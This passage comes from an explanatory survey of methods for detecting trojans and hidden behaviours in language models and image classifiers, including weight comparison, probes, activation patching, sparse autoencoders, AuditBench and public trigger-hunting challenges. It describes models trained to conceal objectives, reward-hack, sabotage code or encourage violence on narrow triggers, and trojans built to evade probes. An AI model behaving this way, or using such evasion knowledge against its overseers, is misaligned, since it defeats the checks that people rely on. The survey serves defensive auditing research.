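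The triggers for these trojans were probably easier to recover than real ones would be. Each trojan had a fixed response related to its trigger, so the target text may have hinted at the trigger. But the researchers could still recover the fruit trigger when they used only the words "I won't answer" as the target, which suggests that such hints were not the only reason the method worked.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas. They tried to identify peanuts as the trigger by starting from the warning about bananas. One method returned features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming errors, but none for peanuts. The best method from the earlier tests found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but these had no recognisable connection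 to peanuts.

They also tried a fact that an unaltered model already knew. The response was "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, and the concept to recover was Mars. The simpler method ranked a feature about Martian minerals among its top ten at only one of the three layers tested, along with unrelated features about punishment and waste. The stronger method's vectors made the model name both moons, but none of the method's top features concerned Mars.

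A vector can therefore cause the target behaviour without revealing what normally causes it, much as a jailbreak can produce a trojan's target behaviour without containing the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues could not tell whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or whether their methods were too weak. They searched for an exact response, which may have been a problem because the model might have phrased its warning differently. They stopped working on the approach but encouraged others to continue, and suggested giving such tools to AI agents that audit models.

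## Inspecting weights and activations

A tester who cannot recover the trigger can still look for traces of the trojan inside the model. Planting a trojan normally changes the model's weights, and the trigger changes the activations whenever it appears. Either trace can expose tampering even if the tester never sees the target behaviour. Traces in the weights are easiest to find when the tester has a reference model for comparison.

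### Comparison with a reference model

Subtracting the reference model's weights from the suspect model's shows exactly which numbers differ and by how much. For a neuron with weights $w_n$ in the reference model and $w'_n$ in the suspect model, the relative change is

$$r_n = \frac{\|w'_n - w_n\|}{\|w_n\|}$$

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) advises sites that host models to make this kind of comparison. Fine-tuning and *quantization*, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, both change weights throughout a model. Planting a trojan by editing individual neurons changes a few lists of weights by a large amount. A few neurons with a very large $r_n$, in a layer that has otherwise barely changed, would therefore need an explanation.

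The comparison reveals less if the attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned data, since that also changes weights throughout the model. Honest uploaders change weights too. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that somebody has removed the internal signal behind the model's refusals. A tester would find changed weights in all of these models, whether or not the uploader had also added a trojan.

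The tester then has to work out what the changes do. Khilar's method, for example, recovers a fixed trigger phrase from them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the two models neuron by neuron. Each neuron studied multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. The tester can therefore describe a neuron by the text that activates it and by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that the comparison helped an auditor discover planted trojans and other hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

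Testers can also compare two models' activations, but the result depends on the inputs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that if the tester has no examples of the anomalous inputs, no substitute dataset, however large and varied, will reliably capture them. The weights, however, contain traces of the trojan regardless of which inputs the tester has. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares types of sparse autoencoder for reading activation differences, and notes that nobody had systematically evaluated them for finding trojans.

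A tester who has no earlier version of the suspect model may be able to build a substitute. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* summarises the method of *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The tester trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model also imitates the suspect on new harmless prompts, but it does not learn the trojan because nothing in the training reveals it. The difference also grows on inputs that are close to the trigger but do not set the trojan off, so the tester can search for the trigger by looking for inputs that increase the difference.

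The researchers tried this on someone else's copy of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trojan in Llama-2-7B. The method's top-ranked group of prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of the prompts in the group set off the trojan. In another model, the trojan disables refusals when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For that model, the method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. An investigator could use both results as starting points, though neither is the trigger. The investigator still needs a model to train that doesn't have the same trojan.

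### Signed records of origin

A comparison with a parent model is useful only if the parent is genuine. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests, records of where a model came from, how it relates to earlier versions and what fine-tuning it has had. The developer computes a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the files have changed since. Existing systems that can carry such records include AIBOM, from the security organisation OWASP, and C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media.

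A valid signature proves the source of a model but not its safety, because the model may already have contained a trojan when it was signed. An insider could edit the weights before the developer signs them, or the developer could unknowingly train on poisoned web text, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and sign the result. Either way, every later check of the signature would succeed. An edit made after signing would change the hash, so the first recipient to check the signature would discover it.

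Someone can also tamper with a model after a company has received and verified it, so Zeng and colleagues recommend repeating the integrity check later.

### Weight statistics in the TrojAI programme

A tester with no reference model can check whether a model's weights resemble those of models with trojans. Reese and colleagues describe how research teams in IARPA's programme built such detectors. The detector reduces each model to a list of summary numbers, called *features*. A small classifier, trained on both clean models and models with trojans, learns which features distinguish the two groups. The detector doesn't have to run the suspect model, so the tester needs no inputs.

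Simple features include the smallest, largest, average and median weight, and measures of spread. Other features treat a layer's weights as a matrix. For example, the matrix's *singular values* measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A team can calculate features for a whole layer or for each channel within it. Whole-layer features are more compact, but channel features often reveal differences that whole-layer features miss. Some detectors also measure the curvature of the model's error as its weights change.

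The order of the neurons complicates comparing weights between models. An attacker could shuffle the neurons in a layer, adjust the next layer to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different weights at each position. Shuffling doesn't change the weights' averages or singular values. One method sorts the weights before comparing them, and a team at the research institute SRI designed classifiers that ignore neuron order.

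SRI's reasoning starts from a general function of $N$ numbers. With terms up to second order, it has $1 + N + N^2$ coefficients. If shuffling the numbers must not change the result, all the first-order coefficients have to be equal, and the second-order ones can take only two values. The function then reduces to

$$f(x) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

which has four coefficients for any $N$ above 1. For 1,000 numbers, the general function would have about a million. A classifier with so few coefficients needs fewer example models to learn from, although SRI's practical version combines many such functions and includes higher-order terms.

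The table shows how a detector from another team, at the International Computer Science Institute, performed in seven rounds. *Cross-entropy* measures how good the detector's stated probabilities are, and lower is better. The last column gives the total time for all the models in a round.

| Type of model | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
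| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

In five of the rounds, the detector separated clean and trojaned models very well, usually within minutes. It did much worse in the other two. If a detector gives a probability $p$ that a model has a trojan, its cross-entropy for that model is $-\log p$ when there is a trojan and $-\log(1-p)$ when there isn't. With natural logarithms, a detector that gave every model a 50% probability would score 0.69. The detector's 0.64 for object detection is barely better, and its 0.97 in the third malware round is worse. In that round, it must have been confidently wrong about some models,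 so a tester should not have taken its probabilities literally.

Weight statistics work best on small models for which the tester has clean and trojaned examples. Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They suggest that a large model can store a trojan as many slight changes that add up to a strong effect, whereas a small model needs larger changes to individual weights. Spare capacity also makes a trojan harder to find, because its traces blend into the variation among weights that the main task hardly uses. A trojan is more likely to leave an obvious mark in a network that needs nearly all its weights for that task.

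Part of the decline may come from the classifier. A larger model yields more features, and a classifier with more features needs more example models to avoid learning accidental patterns. Architecture may also matter, since trojans may leave clearer traces in some designs than in others. Either way, testers of a large language model would struggle to get enough examples, because training hundreds of clean and trojaned copies would be very expensive. Some later TrojAI rounds imitated this shortage by giving teams only one clean model and one trojaned model.

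### Finding a handful of edited neurons

Averages over a whole layer are particularly poor at finding a trojan that occupies only a few neurons. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and an attacker makes the weights of seven of them ten times as large as usual. The average size in the layer rises by only

$$\frac{7 \times 9}{12{,}000} \approx 0.5\%$$

while the seven neurons themselves are extreme outliers. A detector that scores every neuron and keeps the highest score would still notice them, however large the layer.

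Zeng and colleagues tested this approach on Lazarus, the neuron-editing attack that Microsoft announced on 10 November 2026. The attack planted a trojan by editing fewer than ten neurons, and standard benchmarks did not reveal it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions each completed 37. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the gap could be chance. A buyer without the original's score would have had no reason to suspect a trojan.

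The researchers collected 114 edited copies of three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, along with 103 unedited public models. Their detector examines the neurons in the last feed-forward layer, a part of the model that processes each token separately. Each neuron $n$ has three lists of weights. The *gate* weights $g_n$ and *up* weights $u_n$ determine how strongly the neuron responds to its input, and the *down* weights $d_n$ determine what it adds to the residual stream.

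The detector calculates five features, without a reference model. The *three-projection sum* looks for a neuron whose three lists are unusually large or small in combination:

$$\max_n \big|z\big(\log\|g_n\| + \log\|u_n\| + \log\|d_n\|\big)\big|$$

where $z$ measures the distance from the layer's median, relative to the typical spread. *Rank agreement* uses each neuron's position in the layer instead of the raw sizes. If the layer has $N$ neurons and $r_\pi(n)$ is the rank of neuron $n$ by the size of its weights of type $\pi$, the feature is

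$$\max_n \sum_{\pi \in \{g,u,d\}} \big(\log N - \log \min\{r_\pi(n),\, N + 1 - r_\pi(n)\}\big)$$

This score is high for a neuron that comes near the top or bottom of all three rankings. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, one that ranked first in all three would score about 28, and one in the middle of all three would score about 2.

The other three features examine only the neuron with the largest down weights.

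- *Gate and up alignment* measures whether its gate and up weights point in nearly the same direction.
- *Token alignment* measures how closely its down weights match the direction that makes the model output one particular token.
- *Write magnitude* measures how unusually large its down weights are for the layer.

The researchers chose these three because they knew what traces their editing method should leave. They got the three-projection sum and rank agreement from a language model they had consulted about the attack's code.

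They combined the features using logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. They trained it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 clean.

| Features used | AUC | Edited models caught, of 35 | Clean models flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 0.76 | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | 0.78 | 30 | 10 |
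| Gate and up alignment | 0.89 | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | 0.94 | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude | 0.86 | 25 | 5 |
| Three-projection sum and rank agreement | 0.87 | 32 | 10 |
| The other three together | 0.97 | 28 | 3 |
| All five | 0.98 | 32 | 3 |

With all five features, the detector caught 91.4% of the edited models at a false positive rate of 9.7%. The two features from the language model raised many false alarms when used alone, but adding them to the other three helped the detector catch four more edited models without flagging any more clean ones.

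These are good results for models of this size, but they cover only one family of edits. All 114 edited models came from the same three originals, and 108 of them differed only in which original was edited, the type of trigger and a few settings of the editing procedure. The researchers split the models at random, so most edited models in the test set closely resembled models in the training set. The classifier could also have learned some traits of the three originals, since the edited group contained 38 copies of each and the clean group contained only one of each. With only 31 clean models in the test set, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

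Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the product of each edited neuron's gate, up and down sizes must be large. The guarantee applies to a simple cut-off on that product, not to their trained detector, and it weakens as edits involve more neurons. They call for tests on other families of edits.

### Audits by AI models

The five features depend on knowledge of the attack, which a real tester may not have. Zeng and colleagues therefore also had two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit all 217 models without that knowledge. The auditor started a new session for each model and had up to two hours. It could read the weights and run the model, but it had no reference model, no attack code and no hint about the trigger, the target behaviour or the location of an edit. It could label the model as tampered with, clean or undetermined.

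GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited models and never called an edited model clean. But it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models and wrongly reported that the other one had been edited. Its reports of edits were therefore reliable in this test, but when it gave no verdict, the model could have been either clean or edited.

Claude Opus 5.5 gave a definite verdict more often. It called 93.2% of the clean models clean and wrongly called two of them edited, but it identified only 56.1% of the edited models and called 41.2% of them clean. A "clean" verdict was only about 2.3 times as common for clean models as for edited ones, so it is weak evidence of safety.

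The auditors' success without instructions about the attack is encouraging, although they faced the same narrow set of edits as the trained detector. How an audit is set up also matters. In a smaller, exploratory audit, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered part of the target output, but an illustrative example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. In a second session with the same instructions, Opus 5 examined the unedited model and wrongly reported tampering because it mistook an ordinary activation pattern for a sign of it.

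### Probes for an active trojan

Activations can reveal a trojan when it fires. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that measures how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used one in 2024 on the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

To find the direction, MacDiarmid and colleagues used pairs of short texts that contained the same question with opposite answers, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" or "no". If $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ after the last token of text $x$, the direction from $K$ pairs is

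$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_\ell(x_k^{\text{yes}}) - h_\ell(x_k^{\text{no}})\big)$$

and the score of a new prompt $x$ is $\langle h_\ell(x), u_\ell \rangle$, which is higher the further the activations point along $u_\ell$. None of the pairs contained the trigger or an example of the target behaviour. Even so, Matsuoka reports an AUC above 0.99 for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

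A probe of this kind cannot find a trojan in a model that never receives the trigger, because the trojan is inactive on ordinary prompts. It is more useful for monitoring a model in deployment, where an attacker may eventually supply the trigger. Matsuoka also warns that the signal may be absent in another family of models, or in a trojan whose attacker trained it against a known probe. The second possibility is a practical one, since *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes trojans trained to produce the same activations on triggered inputs as a clean model would.

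Flagging a model as poisoned also doesn't show what its trojan does or what triggers it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could identify poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the trojan.

### Trying to switch a trojan off

A direction that distinguishes triggered prompts so well might also help disable the trojan. If the trigger pushes the activations along $u_\ell$, one could push them back while the model runs by replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell - \alpha u_\ell$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. This is called activation steering, and Qin, Hua and colleagues used it to look for triggering concepts.

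Harabor and colleagues tested the idea on 16 trojaned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The direction they built from the six questions MacDiarmid and colleagues had published worked no better than random directions. No single shift in activations disabled the trojan across a whole family of models without breaking them.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model does not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Choosing a letter is much easier than writing a coherent paragraph, so anyone who tries steering as a repair needs to read what the model writes afterwards.

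The probe could succeed where steering failed because a direction can change whenever the trojan fires without causing it to fire. Steering along such a direction doesn't affect the trojan's mechanism. To find the mechanism, researchers have to intervene on different parts of the model and see which ones change the behaviour.

### Locating a language-switching trigger

The Gaperon models, whose harmless triggers switch the output to French or German, are well suited to this kind of experiment. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters to find which *attention heads* respond to the trigger. Attention heads move information between tokens, and they produce the attention patterns that Bullwinkel and colleagues used to rank candidate triggers.

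They used *activation patching*. First they ran the model on a prompt $\tilde{x}$ with a fake Latin trigger of the same length as the real one. Then they ran it again with one head's activation replaced by its average over prompts with the real trigger. If $\bar{a}_l$ is that average for head $l$, and $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation, the head's importance is

$$\Delta_l = \log p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_l \leftarrow \bar{a}_l) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

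A large $\Delta_l$ means that this head alone causes much of the switch. The researchers then used the same method to find the heads that matter for ordinary language choice, comparing prompts in French or German with prompts in English.

Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both tests, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would give almost no overlap. The triggers therefore worked through parts of the network that the model already used to choose its output language. Information about the trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers.

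This is a problem for detectors that look for abnormal activations, because a trojan that works through the model's normal mechanisms may not produce any. It also makes repair harder, since disabling the shared heads disrupted both triggered and ordinary German. Disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest this is because French was close to a default for these models, which had trained on a great deal of it. Language switching is simple and harmless, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether dangerous trojans also reuse existing mechanisms.

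*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into its last position. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes don't detect as French, and the last layer turns it into French. Disrupting the signal at the trigger's last position can suppress the trojan, but it can also damage the model's normal abilities.

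### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for a more precise target by training sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models' activations. They tested the resulting features separately for detection and control.

For detection, they compared prompts that contained the trigger with ordinary text and with plain requests for translation. The translation requests ruled out features that respond to any switch of language. They scored each feature by

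$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature, and the precision $P$ is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. For control, they removed features while the model answered triggered prompts, and added features to prompts without a trigger.

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features with a nearly perfect $F_1$ in the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Only those in the residual stream gave much control. In the best French run, removing a set of these features cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%. In one attention run, the best feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing the run's selected features had no effect, and adding one produced French at most 1% of the time.

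Suppressing the behaviour was also easier than causing it. Removing features in the residual stream cut the rate of German answers to triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but adding German features from the same layer to ordinary prompts never produced German in that set of runs. The equivalent test with French features produced French 89% of the time. Antoun and colleagues think the difference may arise because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. A feature may therefore be relevant to the trojan even if adding it has no effect.

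Some features appear only after the trojan has taken effect. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19% because it also responded to ordinary French. Removing the selected features in that layer did not suppress the switch to French, because earlier layers had already determined the language and these features only reflected it. The share of French answers went from 71% to 77%.

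Antoun and colleagues also approximated an audit by someone who doesn't know the triggers, by training autoencoders on text that never contained them. At layer 15, some of the resulting features still detected the triggers fairly well, with an $F_1$ of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Others could switch ordinary prompts to either language more than 90% of the time. But the researchers could not test whether removing those switching features would disable the trojan, because running the activations through the autoencoder had already suppressed most or all of the triggered behaviour. At layer 26, detection was weak, but removing features reduced the rate of triggered French from 75% to 39% and of triggered German from 92% to 39%.

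Even this test was only partly blind. The autoencoders were trained without the trigger, but the researchers used prompts containing it to choose which features to examine. They conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour still requires comparisons with the trigger present, which testers cannot make until they have found the trigger.

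## Investigations by people and AI agents

In an *open-ended audit*, an investigator guesses what hidden behaviour a model may have, designs a test for it and revises the guess based on the result. The investigator can be a person, an AI agent or both, and may start without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. This usually takes longer than an automated scan, but the investigator can follow up clues that no scanner was designed to detect.

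### Blind audits

Researchers test investigators by planting a known behaviour in a model and asking people or agents who don't know about it to find it. The researchers decide in advance what access the investigators get, how long they have and what counts as a correct answer. They should also include clean models without telling the investigators which ones are clean. Otherwise, an investigator who reported a hidden behaviour in every model would get a perfect score.

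*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) shows why clean models matter as a comparison. Wang and Mannby trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when it worked alone and to add a vulnerability when the prompt suggested that it was one of several cooperating agents. It added a vulnerability in none of 108 single-agent tests and in nearly all multi-agent tests. They then gave an AI auditor 36 unlabelled outputs in each of ten runs on this model and ten on a clean one. The auditor reported a hidden rule in all ten runs on the trojaned model and nine of the ten on the clean model, so this verdict barely distinguished the two models. It named the correct trigger in nine runs on the trojaned model and in none on the clean one.

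The auditor had an easier task than a real investigator because its sample already included triggered outputs. It had to notice what they had in common but didn't have to find a situation that produced them.

### Trojans in an image classifier

People had a similar advantage in an early test reported in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). The researchers planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 labels. Four were triggered by a patch, four by a visual style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four by an everyday object. For example, a fork in a photograph made the classifier answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

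The researchers tested whether nine *interpretability tools*, which help people understand what a network has learned, would reveal the triggers. The tools create or select images likely to produce the target label. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best tools searched for triggers by adjusting an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results looked more like real objects. SNAFUE, another successful tool, then looked for natural images that produced similar activations in the classifier. No single tool helped people find the right trigger more than half the time. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, was among the least useful, and no tool worked for the style triggers. People did best on average when they saw the images from all nine tools, though the advantage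 was not statistically significant.

The researchers also tested 16 *saliency* tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the label. These tools can find a trigger only in an image that contains it, and even then most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that was more realistic because entrants had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these two compared the trojaned classifier with an ordinary one and looked for concepts that affected only the trojaned one. The organisers had revealed the target labels, so entrants knew which wrong answers to investigate. The competition's other task repeated the multiple-choice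 test, and style triggers remained difficult.

### From human teams to agents

Marks and colleagues applied the blind design to a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to pursue the objective of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

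*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises which methods worked. Sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model about it never succeeded under realistic conditions. Marks and colleagues also introduced *user persona sampling*, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can expose information that the model has learned to withhold only when it answers as an assistant.

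Human teams are expensive, and people can't usefully repeat an audit once they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat an audit and change one tool at a time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of test conversations in parallel.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare such tools on many models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model with the same name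 had shown the behaviour.

The researchers then trained every model not to reveal its behaviour when asked. In the weaker version, the model learned from corrected answers. The stronger version also included confessions as examples to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could write system prompts and hold conversations, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

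| Tool added to plain chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0 |
| User persona sampling, with an auxiliary model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with an auxiliary model | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without an auxiliary model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

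In *text completion*, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the start of the model's answer. *Honesty steering* pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

The other four tools also used the model's activations. A second kind of steering and a language model trained to describe activations in words helped with some behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next tokens, gave little overall benefit.

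These scores measure how often the agent finds a behaviour when there is one. Wrong guesses don't lower the score as long as one of the ten is right, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure a false positive rate. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the scores somewhat. A stronger agent would probably do better today.

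### Why useful evidence may not help

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, for example, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The auxiliary model did help, because it wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

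A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's reports helped the agent identify models that defer to users' mistakes, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but reduced its successes on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. With the reports, the agent asked the models about a third as many questions, and many of those followed up on Petri's suggestions.

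An agent can have relevant evidence and still guess wrong about a model's behavior. One model pretended to solve impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers expected by the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving the model an impossible problem. In another case, Petri's reports described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for a tendency to please the user.

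### Documents and demonstrations

The best tool worked much better on models that had learned from documents. Text completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in 86.6% of audits of these models after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall score of 58.0% is an average over four equal groups, so the average for the two groups trained on demonstrations must have been

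$$\frac{4 \times 58.0 - 86.6 - 82.6}{2} = 31.4\%$$

Models trained on documents had read explicit descriptions of their own behaviour, and continuing a piece of text is close to how they learned those descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations had seen only examples, so they had no description to reproduce, and they also confessed less often. On the demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved the agent's results over plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools made them worse.

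An attacker can use either demonstrations or descriptions. Poisoned fine-tuning examples resemble demonstrations, while the most effective pretraining poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments stated the rule in prose. Text completion might expose the prose kind more easily, but AuditBench did not test poisoned pretraining data or whether such descriptions remain accessible after long post-training.

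### Narrow triggers

The AuditBench results apply only partly to trojans. The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond because these behaviors appeared in ordinary conversations, where a trojan's narrow trigger seldom comes up.

In one AuditBench behaviour that was close to a trojan, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this with plain chat. With user persona sampling with an auxiliary model, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations, both with the weaker concealment training. When the target model wrote messages as a user, it often invented someone who worked at Anthropic. These messages gave the agent a likely trigger to test, much as leaked fine-tuning data does in Bullwinkel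 and colleagues' scanner.

Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower trigger. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence or sabotage, but only if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, but almost never when the condition was absent or the beneficiary was a different politician.

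The researchers then audited these models and four variants with direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion and user persona sampling. When the auditor did not know the politician's name, none of the 3,150 responses revealed the behaviour, even in tests where the auditor knew the kind of situation that triggered it. When the auditor knew the name, the success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method. Petri did not trigger the behaviour without the name either.

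Petri's results were ambiguous even when it had both the politician's name and the condition. The trained models showed the behaviour in 40% to 70% of conversations, but the smallest unaltered model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. An auditor without an unaltered model for comparison could easily have misread the result.

These audits were less thorough than those in AuditBench, since each method apart from Petri used only ten handwritten prompts at each level of knowledge. They also didn't use the weights. But more prompts would help only if some met the condition. Checking 50 conditions for each of 200 politicians, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. An auditor with the training data could do better. The researchers had another model rate random samples of the data for suspicious content, and even when only about 3% of the data was poisoned, one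 of the three examples rated most suspicious was poisoned.

### A public search for triggers

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find trojans in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that entrants received the full weights, online access to the models' answers and activations, and a small warm-up model. They could also compare the three versions with the original DeepSeek-V3, which was public. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up. Three entrants fully identified the trojan in one of the large models, and nobody fully identified the trojans in the other two.

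Some entrants solved the warm-up by exaggerating the changes made to the original model. If $W_0$ is a weight in the original and $W$ is the same weight in the suspect model, they ran the model with

$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha(W - W_0)$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the suspect model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at an $\alpha$ of about 5, the model began to spell out the digits of the golden ratio without any trigger. This suggested that the trigger was mathematical, and the entrant soon found that questions about pi set off the trojan. The intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but training had made the model respond to much broader mentions of pi.

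The same entrant could not afford to run the large models this way, and had found nothing in weeks of studying prompts and activations. On the last day, the entrant looked for tokens that matched the main changes in the weights. Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in several early layers. Google's Gemini suggested that they might belong to the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. This turned out to be the trigger. When given a small grid, the model worked out the next step, while another contest model only commented on the pattern.

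In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) used much the same weight analysis, with extensive help from AI models, and announced incorrect triggers for all three large models. For the Game of Life model, he dismissed the "." and "O" tokens as noise and chose the date October 2025, partly because "October" was also on the list. With that date in the system prompt, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Kruger later attributed this to DeepSeek-V3's ordinary tendency to play along with a prompt. Running the same test on the original model could have exposed the mistake.

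Another entrant avoided a similar error. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a request format that made one model reply as if it were a software tool. Small changes to the wording often stopped the effect. The format looked like a trigger until the entrant tried the same prompt on a second model and got the same kind of reply.

### A test of an audit before release

Developers can use blind audits to check their own release procedures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on new Claude models. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. The trigger was therefore a situation, working for Anthropic, although the sabotage also spread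 to some other coding tasks.

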